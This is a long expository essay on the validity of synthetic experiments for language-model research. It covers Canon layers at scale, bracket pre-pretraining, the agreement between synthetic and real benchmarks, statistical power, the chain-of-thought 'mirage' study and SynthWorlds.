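Allen-Zhu has done the most extensive test of whether synthetic findings hold at scale. It centers on Canon layers, which are small additions to a language model that let each token take information directly from its neighbors. A transformer otherwise moves information between tokens only through attention, even when a token needs nothing more than the word before it. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the model, a Canon layer replaces it with

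h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃,

where the model learns the weights w, one for each number in the list. Canon layers add at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters.

Allen-Zhu developed Canon layers using five synthetic tasks, on which they roughly doubled the depth of reasoning. But in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, the gains were generally smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

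In a follow-up, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models of 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Sixteen were transformers. The other 48 were linear models, which compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at each one. The linear models used three designs, GLA, GDN and Mamba2, of which GLA has the simplest memory.

Canon layers helped transformers in every matched comparison. At 8 billion parameters, they raised the average over 13 standard benchmarks from 66.9 to 67.7 and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6 to 62.4. The model with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score. For each combination of model size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them.

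The transformers with Canon layers also used less rotary position encoding, so their gain can't be attributed to the Canon layers alone. For the linear models, Allen-Zhu added only Canon layers, and the average benchmark scores of GLA and GDN still rose at every size. This makes it more likely that the Canon layers were responsible.

Allen-Zhu sets the synthetic findings beside the results on real text:

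| Synthetic finding | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, using less rotary encoding helps on texts longer than those in training | Held | Held for the two changes together |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Held in almost every case |
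| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Lost in noise | Held |
| A smaller output gate, the part that rescales a layer's output, improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Held, in unpublished runs |
| Linear models are poor at retrieving information from their input | Visible but less convincing | Held |
| Linear models learn multi-hop reasoning more slowly | All models failed | Nearly all models guessed |

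Six of the seven findings held, though the one about the output gate rests on unpublished runs on both sides of the comparison. Three of the other five had been invisible or lost in noise in the smaller experiment.

The list leaves out a prediction that failed. The synthetic study concluded that Canon layers never hurt the performance of linear models. But throughout the second half of training in the larger runs, Mamba2 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with the layers than without them. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression.

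The last row of the table covers questions that require two or more steps without written reasoning. In Allen-Zhu's test, a model reads the birth years of three people. It also reads about three more people, but learns only whose birth year each of them shares. It must then give the birth year of one of these three. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within 5 points of that. Those transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

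### Whether real training is the weaker instrument

Allen-Zhu at first judged the synthetic tasks against training on real text, but ended up with nearly the opposite view. The synthetic tasks revealed differences in models of under 100 million parameters, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. Training on real text revealed some of these differences only in much larger runs, which cost about $100,000 each at 8 billion parameters. It didn't reveal the difference in multi-hop reasoning.

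The synthetic tasks are clearly the more sensitive test, but a sensitive test can still measure a difference that matters little in practice. A synthetic experiment measures how quickly each architecture learns a skill from training data with plenty of examples of it. Ordinary web text may contain too few examples for any of the architectures to learn the skill, and then the difference between them, though real, would hardly affect a model trained on web text. The successful predictions make the multi-hop finding more believable, but they do not test it.

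Such a test seems feasible without much larger models. A researcher could mix the same number of two-hop examples into the web text for each architecture, so that most models score above chance, and then compare the architectures. Allen-Zhu already recommends adding such examples early in pretraining because the skill is hard to add later.

The successful predictions are also not fully independent, because Allen-Zhu invented the synthetic tasks, ran the experiments, chose the real tests, wrote some of those tests and decided which findings to compare. The synthetic study already mentions early results from the larger runs, and its comparisons with GDN first appeared in a revised version, so it is unclear which predictions came before the results. None of this implies the results are wrong. The code, scores and training curves are public, and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored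 2.5 points higher than a similar model that Nvidia had trained on the same data, so Allen-Zhu did not make Canon layers look good by using a weak baseline. The evidence would still be more convincing if another group published its predictions from the synthetic tasks before training the large models.

### No effect, or too noisy to see

After the smaller experiment, a researcher could easily have concluded that Canon layers do nothing for real models. To tell whether a change has no effect or the experiment is too noisy to show one, it helps to work out how many runs would be needed. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation s, and the true gain is δ, then the number of runs of each design that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain is about

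n = 2 × (2.8 × s / δ)².

In the larger experiment, Canon layers raised the smallest transformer's benchmark average by 1.2 points after training on a trillion tokens. If the true gain had been the same in the smaller experiment, and scores had varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting it would have taken about 25 runs of each design. With only one or two runs, a real gain could easily have gone undetected.

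A confidence interval is more informative than the label "not significant" because it shows which effects the results still allow. Suppose two designs differ by 0.2 points. A 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9 rules out a gain of 1.2 points, but one from −3 to 3.4 rules out neither a useful gain nor a serious loss.

Another check is to include a change known to matter. In the smaller experiment, GLA did clearly worse without its built-in component for mixing nearby tokens, which is similar to a Canon layer. The experiment could therefore detect an effect that large, so its failure to show a gain for transformers suggests only that any gain was smaller.

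More runs don't help when every model is guessing. A thousand runs of the two-hop test on small models would give a precise difference of about zero, but this would show only that none of the models had learned the skill. The researcher has to make the test easier or improve the training.

The number of test questions matters as well. Going from 35 to 38 correct answers out of 48 is an improvement of about 6 points. A researcher would need about 700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of that size, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same questions and the analysis pairs their answers.

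Averaging over the course of training removes noise between saved versions of a model, but not noise from the random seed. In Allen-Zhu's runs, MMLU scores varied by 2 to 3 points from one saved version to the next, so comparing whole training curves was better than comparing final scores. But all the versions from one run share the same seed, and if that seed was lucky, the whole curve may be too high.

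### A benefit that outlived its explanation

A finding that a training method helps can hold for larger models even if the explanation for it doesn't. Researchers found that small models learn language more efficiently if they first train briefly on artificial sequences, such as strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Brackets nest somewhat like clauses in a sentence, and the usual explanation was that the model learns about structure in a way that helps it learn grammar.

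Earlier experiments had used models of at most 1 billion parameters and usually under 2 billion tokens of text, so the benefit of training on brackets first might have been a head start that larger models or longer training would erase. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), training models of up to 7 billion parameters on brackets for 500 steps and then on ordinary pretraining data.

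The gain from starting training with brackets mostly persisted. The researchers tested three model sizes on four mixtures of pretraining data, and the average score over ten benchmarks rose by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations. Models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, gained 1.6 points on one mixture and 1.2 on another. Models with 7 billion parameters gained less, 0.6 points on average. On one mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model that had started with brackets scored higher after 63 billion tokens than an ordinary one did after 84 billion.

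The extra 500 steps alone don't explain the gain. Using those steps to train on additional ordinary text changed the models' scores by −0.2 to 0.4 points on average, depending on model size.

If the brackets had helped by teaching grammar, the models should have become better at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. In the same 12 combinations, Yamaguchi and colleagues found only one stable improvement, which they define as an average gain larger than its standard deviation across saved versions of the model. They conclude that there is no consistent evidence for the grammatical explanation. Their caution is appropriate because the grammar test was so noisy that it could easily have hidden a modest benefit. In one long run, the difference went from 3.1 points in favor of the brackets after 42 billion tokens to 15.5 points against them after 100 billion.

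Comparing different artificial tasks gives better evidence against the grammatical explanation. In one task with no grammar, the model saw successive states of a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbors. This raised the average score of 3-billion-parameter models by 1.2 points, almost as much as the 1.3 points from brackets. The benefit therefore does not require learning something like grammar.

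Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the useful tasks teach models to find a particular earlier position in a long text, such as the opening bracket that matches a closing one. In all 12 main combinations, models trained on brackets became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. The longer runs support this explanation less well, because the benchmark average was higher at all 14 measured points but list repetition had improved at only ten of them. Researchers could test the explanation directly by varying the distance between matching brackets, keeping the rest of the task the same, and checking whether the benefit changes.

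Training first on one task, Set, in which the model copies a sequence but leaves out repeated symbols, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. This is surprising because *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (Wu, Li and Liang, 2022) had found that Set gave a 60-million-parameter model 65% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. But the two results aren't directly comparable. The 2022 model went straight from Set to its final tasks and was compared with a model that had no pretraining. In the 2026 experiment, the model trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text after Set, and was compared with one trained on the text alone.

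The 2022 experiment also shows how easy it is to wrongly credit a synthetic task with teaching a skill. Wu, Li and Liang took models trained on synthetic tasks, kept only the average and spread of the weights in each part of the network, and filled in new random weights to match. This removed whatever the models had learned about particular symbols or rules, but it still gave 39% of the benefit of natural pretraining. Part of the advantage of synthetic pretraining therefore came from starting with weights of a suitable size.

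### Whether synthetic and real tests rank models alike

Researchers also compare synthetic and real tests by giving both to many models and checking whether they rank the models in the same order. This tests an explanation less directly than repeating the experiment does. The rankings can match because larger models do better on both tests, even if models fail them for different reasons. The rankings can also differ when the synthetic test explains a failure correctly, because it tests one skill and the benchmark requires many.

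Most of the recent evidence concerns long texts. The needle-in-a-haystack test, a popular synthetic test, hides an artificial sentence in unrelated text and asks the model for the number it contains. *HELMET* (2024) compared how synthetic tests and more realistic tasks ranked 35 models at a length of 128,000 tokens. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. No synthetic test had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks. Most models scored either perfectly or close to zero on the original needle test, so it could hardly distinguish among them. *MMLongBench* (2025) similarly found that no needle task correlated strongly with the wider set of tasks across 46 models that handle both images and text.

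In Allen-Zhu's larger runs, a needle test missed a difference between transformers and linear models. With 500 tokens of text, all 24 combinations of architecture and size scored at least 99.4% on that test. On a test that instead scattered five people's birth years through 500 tokens of Wikipedia text, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but the linear models scored between 72.5% and 98.2%. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 68.2%, while both transformers of that size scored above 97%. Standard benchmarks also missed the difference, and some of the linear models scored higher than the transformers on them.

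The birth-year test is just as synthetic as the needle test, so artificiality alone doesn't explain why the needle test didn't show the gap. Allen-Zhu suggests that a strange sentence about a magic number is easy to remember because it stands out from its surroundings, while a birth year looks like any other fact. The birth-year result also held on a set of questions about real passages, where the transformers again did better than the linear models, though by a smaller margin.

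Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, argue more generally that synthetic tests are poor substitutes for real tasks. They trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. One used ordinary rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each token's representation at different speeds. The other two changed the slowest rotations, either removing them abruptly or weakening them gradually. These are some of the scores at 64,000 tokens:

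| | Ordinary | Removed abruptly | Weakened gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing real documents | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| Questions about real documents | 7.7 | 10.3 | 15.1 |
| Single needle | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| One needle among similar ones | 96.0 | 89.3 | 99.7 |
| Looking up a value in a long list | 24.2 | 11.2 | 31.4 |

The single-needle test missed a large difference in summarizing. But the other two synthetic tests in the table, and a fourth not shown there, ranked the versions in the same order as the average of Li and colleagues' four kinds of real task. At 128,000 tokens, none of the four synthetic tests gave the right order. Three versions of one model are too few for a general conclusion, but these results suggest that how useful a synthetic test is depends on how difficult it is for the models being tested. They don't show that synthetic tests in general are uninformative.

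Earlier studies of shorter tasks also had mixed results. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 therefore means the tests agree on 90% of pairs.

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared tests of whether a model can recombine familiar parts, including SCAN, the set of artificial commands from 2017. They ranked six kinds of model on 18 versions of four datasets and measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.54 between two versions of human-written datasets, 0.22 between two synthetic ones, and only 0.19 between a synthetic and a human-written one, which means the two rankings put about 60% of model pairs in the same order.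 Even repeating the same test with different random seeds gave a τ of only 0.76.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from models that score near zero. On the SCAN test that holds out combinations with "jump", one kind of model scored 95% and the other five scored between 0% and 0.4%. The order of those five is mostly chance, but comparisons among them account for ten of the 15 pairs used to calculate τ. Low agreement in such a case is weak evidence that the tests measure different things.

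Liu, Lee and colleagues found much better agreement between benchmarks in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021). They trained and tested 20 kinds of model on each of 32 question-answering benchmarks. The human-written benchmarks usually agreed closely, with τ between 0.69 and 0.94. Two benchmarks generated by a program that deleted words from children's books agreed almost as well with SQuAD, a widely used human-written benchmark, with τ of 0.85 and 0.88.

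The bAbI tasks, in which simulated characters walk between rooms, did not agree well with the human-written benchmarks. Liu, Lee and colleagues then built a synthetic benchmark that did, even without using natural language. It agreed only when its questions required skills that also help on the human-written benchmarks, such as recognizing that a question and a passage express the same thing in different words.

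## Deciding what a synthetic result allows one to claim

If models rank in the same order in a synthetic environment and on a benchmark, that doesn't show that they fail for the same reason in both. A researcher who has shown that a factor causes failures in the environment therefore needs a further argument before claiming that it causes failures on the benchmark.

### From the environment to the benchmark

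The argument has four premises: the factor is present in the benchmark, it acts there in the same way as in the synthetic environment, no other factor masks it, and it accounts for a noticeable share of the failures. For example, the factor could be length, where a model fails more often on problems that need more steps than any in its training.

To show that a benchmark has longer problems than the training data, a researcher has to count the steps in both. For most commercial models, outsiders can count only the steps in the benchmark problems.

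Length may also affect the model differently in real math problems. A longer path on a map needs more moves of the same kind, but a longer math problem may also need an unfamiliar theorem. To test this, a researcher could shorten real problems by supplying an intermediate result and check whether the model fails less often. The supplied result should replace only routine steps, because removing the hardest step would change more than the length.

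Other factors can hide the effect of problem length. The model may have memorized the answer to a long problem or use software for the calculation, so the length does not make it fail. Or it may lack a fact that the problem requires, so it fails at any length. The researcher can check for this by varying the length with and without the suspected factor, for example with the software switched on and off.

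An argument with four premises can be weak even when each premise is likely. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or about 41%. But a researcher who can change the factor on the benchmark itself can skip most of this reasoning. If shortening the problems lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points, length must be present, active, unmasked and noticeable. In that case, the synthetic experiment was useful mainly because it suggested what to change.

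### How much of the failure a factor explains

A large effect in an environment can be a small one on a benchmark, because researchers usually build environments in which every problem has the factor. Suppose a factor raises the failure rate from 10% to 60%. If a share q of the benchmark's items have it, then

failure rate = 10% + q × 50 percentage points.

| Items with the factor | Failure rate | Points added | Share of failures it explains |
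|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 50 | 83% |
| 20% | 20% | 10 | 50% |
| 2% | 11% | 1 | 9% |

In the last row, a benchmark of 1,000 items has 20 with the factor, and the model fails 12 of them. It also fails 98 of the other 980, or 10%. At that rate, two of the 12 failures would have happened without the factor, so the factor explains ten of the 110 failures. Counting all 12 would slightly overstate its importance.

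An 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 11% requires about 15,000 items in each of two runs. But if the researcher sorts the items by whether they have the suspected factor, 12 failures among the 20 items with it are clearly distinguishable from 98 among the 980 without it. Those 20 items may be harder for some other reason, so the researcher should remove the factor from them and test the model again.

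Masking reduces the effect further. In the environment, the factor caused failure in 56% of the items that the model would otherwise have solved (50 of every 90). Suppose that 80% of the affected benchmark items would fail anyway because the model lacks a necessary fact. If the factor causes failure in 56% of the remaining 20%, it raises the failure rate among the affected items by only 11 points instead of 50.

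A cause with a small share can't explain why the overall score is low, but it can still be important if it affects the items that matter most to users, such as the few questions about drug doses in a general medical test.

### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

A broad claim based on a very small environment is a hard test of these premises. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is largely "a brittle mirage". They say it works on problems close to the training data but breaks down under even moderate changes.

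Their environment, DataAlchemy, consists of strings of letters and two main operations. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The shift moves the first letter to the end. When asked to apply ROT-13 and then the shift to APPL, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN. The strings had two to six letters. The researchers trained models of between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch.

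The experiments changed the test problems in three ways. One was to change the task by using combinations of operations that were not in the training data. A model tested on the combination it had trained on got everything right. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations got the fourth pair right in only 0.01% of cases. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer.

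A model trained only on ROT-13 followed by the shift, then tested on the reverse order, got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could write out the steps in the order it had learned and still reach the right answer.

To test changes of length, the researchers trained models on four-letter strings. The models got every new four-letter string right, but none with two, three, five or six letters. In one example, a model given five letters returned four. To test changes of format, they inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell as they altered more symbols.

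Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns at every model size. They also fine-tuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of problem. Both scored perfectly on the kind they had trained on, but on a new pair of operations LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations in a row, both scored zero on problems with one operation and close to zero on problems with three.

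### Whether the small models' failures say much about large ones

A model could not have worked out the answers to some of the tests. In the hardest change of task, a model trained only on applying the shift twice had to apply ROT-13 twice. It had never seen the symbol for ROT-13, so it couldn't know what the symbol meant. A person with the same training would also have scored zero. Zhao and colleagues define an intermediate test that combines a familiar operation with a new one, which creates the same problem. However, one of their examples uses only a familiar operation. These zeros are no more informative about reasoning than the failures on impossible river crossings.

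The format tests have a related weakness. Deleting a letter also changes the length of the string, and replacing a letter with noise can remove information that the answer depends on. One of two figures for LLaMA3-8B at the lowest noise level is also probably wrong, because the model got 32% of the answers exactly right but averaged only 0.04 on BLEU, a measure of overlap on which an exact match scores 1.

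The failure on the fourth pair of operations is more convincing, because the training data included both operations in both positions. But training on three pairs of only two operations does little to make a model learn the operations as separate parts. On SCAN, adding a few dozen combinations to the training data fixed most of a similar failure. Training on pairs drawn from 100 operations and testing on the pairs left out would show whether the failure comes from chain-of-thought reasoning in general or from the narrow training data.

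The length tests are similarly narrow, because a model trained only on four-letter strings can learn to always write four letters. The strongest map model, which had trained on paths of many lengths, still solved most paths of 21 to 30 steps. Zhao and colleagues also found that their models did better at unfamiliar lengths when the training text was grouped so that the models saw a range of lengths.

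A language model trained on a large part of the web has seen far more kinds of problem than this, so the cause may not act the same way in such a model. The two fine-tuned models provide less evidence about this than they seem to, because their fine-tuning may have taught them to apply exactly two operations whatever the question asked. It used 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats, nearly all in the same format. The result shows that large models can become rigid after narrow training, but most users don't train a model this way before asking it a question.

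A fairer test would leave the large models as they are, explain the two operations in the prompt, and vary the number of operations and the length of the string. Varying the training method would also be useful, because Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that RL taught a model to combine similar string operations while next-token training did not. Developers now use RL to train most reasoning models, so a failure after next-token training alone may not carry over to them.

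Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. In simplified form, their bound is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for the size of the sample,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ is the distance between the training and test data, from 0 to 1. If none of the test problems could have appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. That is twice the largest possible error, so the bound says nothing about how well the model will do. More generally, an upper limit on error can guarantee success when the data are similar, but it can't predict failure when they are different.

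The map models' results show that this kind of distance doesn't determine success. None of the test questions on new maps could have appeared in the models' shortest-path training, yet the models solved most of them, presumably in part because pretraining had included those maps. Success therefore depends on how the new problems differ from the old ones, which Δ doesn't measure. For length, Zhao and colleagues derive their measure of difference from a formula for the model's error, so we would expect larger differences to go with more errors.

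The training data of commercial models is unknown, which makes it hard to measure how far a test question is from that data. Without that measurement, nobody can show that a model failed a benchmark question because the question was too far from its training data.

The study shows that a model can write correct steps followed by a wrong answer, or wrong steps followed by a correct one, which matters to anyone who relies on the written steps to check an answer. The experiments don't show how often this happens in large models, and they don't justify calling chain-of-thought reasoning in general a mirage.

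### Knowledge that artificial tasks remove

Invented tasks keep models from recalling the answers, but people usually ask models about the real world, where knowledge helps. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes a failure on an invented task ambiguous. The reasoning may be too hard, or the model may lack the background knowledge it normally uses.

To separate the two, they built two versions of the same world from Wikidata, a public database. One version keeps the real names, and the other replaces them with invented names of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Both versions have the same documents, facts and links, about 161,000 facts in all. For example, a question about the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born becomes a question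 about Derek Veylan that requires the same reasoning.

The difference in scores measures how much the model benefits from what it already knows:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names.

Gu and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on 1,200 such questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched the correct answer. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 with real names and close to zero with invented ones. Letting them search the documents once raised both scores but widened the gap between them, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was smaller than without documents, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

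When the researchers gave the models all the necessary documents, mixed with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. Unfamiliar names therefore didn't make the reasoning itself harder. Most of the difference came from finding the right documents. Someone who had tested the models only in the invented world, with search, might have wrongly concluded that they were bad at combining facts.

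The advantage persisted more in a second task, in which a model had to get from one page to another by following links. GPT-5-mini and two versions of Kimi K2 did about 30 points better with real names when they saw only the links, and the other models did about 20 points better. Showing the text of each page reduced the advantage by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini, but did not remove it. The models' reasoning suggests that real names let them use knowledge from outside the pages. With real names and only the links, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not seen on any page in 48% of its steps, and one model, looking for Brussels, noted that Ghent is in Belgium.

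Knowledge can mask a cause of failure in the same way. A model that plans poorly on an invented map may do well on a real one, because it already knows that the road from Paris to Marseille passes Lyon. The weakness remains and may reappear on a route that nobody has written about.

To check for this kind of masking in a benchmark, Gu and colleagues suggest changing the notation in mathematics problems or consistently renaming the software libraries in programming problems. If longer problems raised the failure rate by 30 points in the renamed version but by 5 in the original, the model's knowledge would be masking most of the effect of length. Gu and colleagues caution that their results come from one way of building the two worlds and that other designs might give different results.

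### Experiments that need not resemble the world

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), arguing that some experiments are not meant to explain what happens outside the laboratory. If a theory predicts what should happen in a laboratory, the laboratory is the right place to test it. An experiment may also show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do want to generalize, the artificial setting can sometimes strengthen their case.

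This defense applies to several synthetic studies. The claim that RL never gives a model new abilities covers every case, so one clear counterexample refutes it, however artificial the task. Setting BERT's weights by hand proved that the model could solve every logic problem, and no benchmark could have made that result more certain. The maps show that a model can solve both halves of a path and still fail on the whole path.

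The defense doesn't cover a study that draws conclusions about the world. Tong and colleagues recommend how to choose training data, and Allen-Zhu recommends architectures for real language models. Both recommendations needed evidence from outside the synthetic environments, which is why the MathQA experiment and the 64 larger models matter. Shojaee and colleagues go beyond their four puzzles when they claim a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' advice to people who use chain-of-thought reasoning in medicine, finance and law also goes beyond their results, although having experts check such reasoning is sensible for other reasons.

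An artificial setting can make a case stronger, as Mook argued, but this depends on whether it makes the task easier or harder. Success is stronger evidence when the setting makes the task harder. The map models had no written reasoning and no knowledge beyond their maps, so their success on new maps is good evidence that such a skill can develop from little. Failure is stronger evidence when the task has been made easier, as in the running-total task, where models made mistakes even when given the plan and the knowledge. The failures in DataAlchemy are weaker evidence because the small models and very narrow training data both made failure likely.

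Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow problem "enables rigorous and well-controlled analysis, but inevitably reduces realism". They also argue that planning a path is closely related to reasoning and mathematics. That makes it reasonable to look for the same causes of failure there, but it doesn't show that they are present. They did not test their findings about long paths and RL on real data, so those findings have been shown only for maps.

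### Matching the claim to the evidence

The claim that a failure cannot be fixed is the hardest to support, because it covers methods that nobody has tried. After extending both SFT and RL on the same data, Tong and colleagues wrote that more training "cannot resolve the fundamental limitation in length scaling". This fits their results for more training on the same data. But they also repaired the failure by training on slightly longer paths, which shows how risky it is to infer a permanent limit from a few failed remedies.

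A proof can support the claim that a model can't solve a task if the proof's assumptions match the model and the way people use it. For example, a proof that a transformer can't solve a task in a single pass may not apply once the model writes out its steps. Without a proof, researchers can say only that the remedies they tried didn't work.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
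| The failure can happen | One clear case, after ruling out chance and faults in the environment | A model writes correct steps and then a wrong answer |
| The factor causes failures in this setting | A comparison that changes only that factor, repeated with several random seeds | Adding a few slightly longer paths reduces failures at 30 steps |
| The factor explains failures on a benchmark | Support for all four premises, or a change to the factor on the benchmark that removes a noticeable share of failures | Changing how the harness handles memory nearly triples a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 |
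| The failure cannot be fixed | A proof that covers the model, the task and the way people use the model | No model can get six pairs across the river in a three-seat boat |
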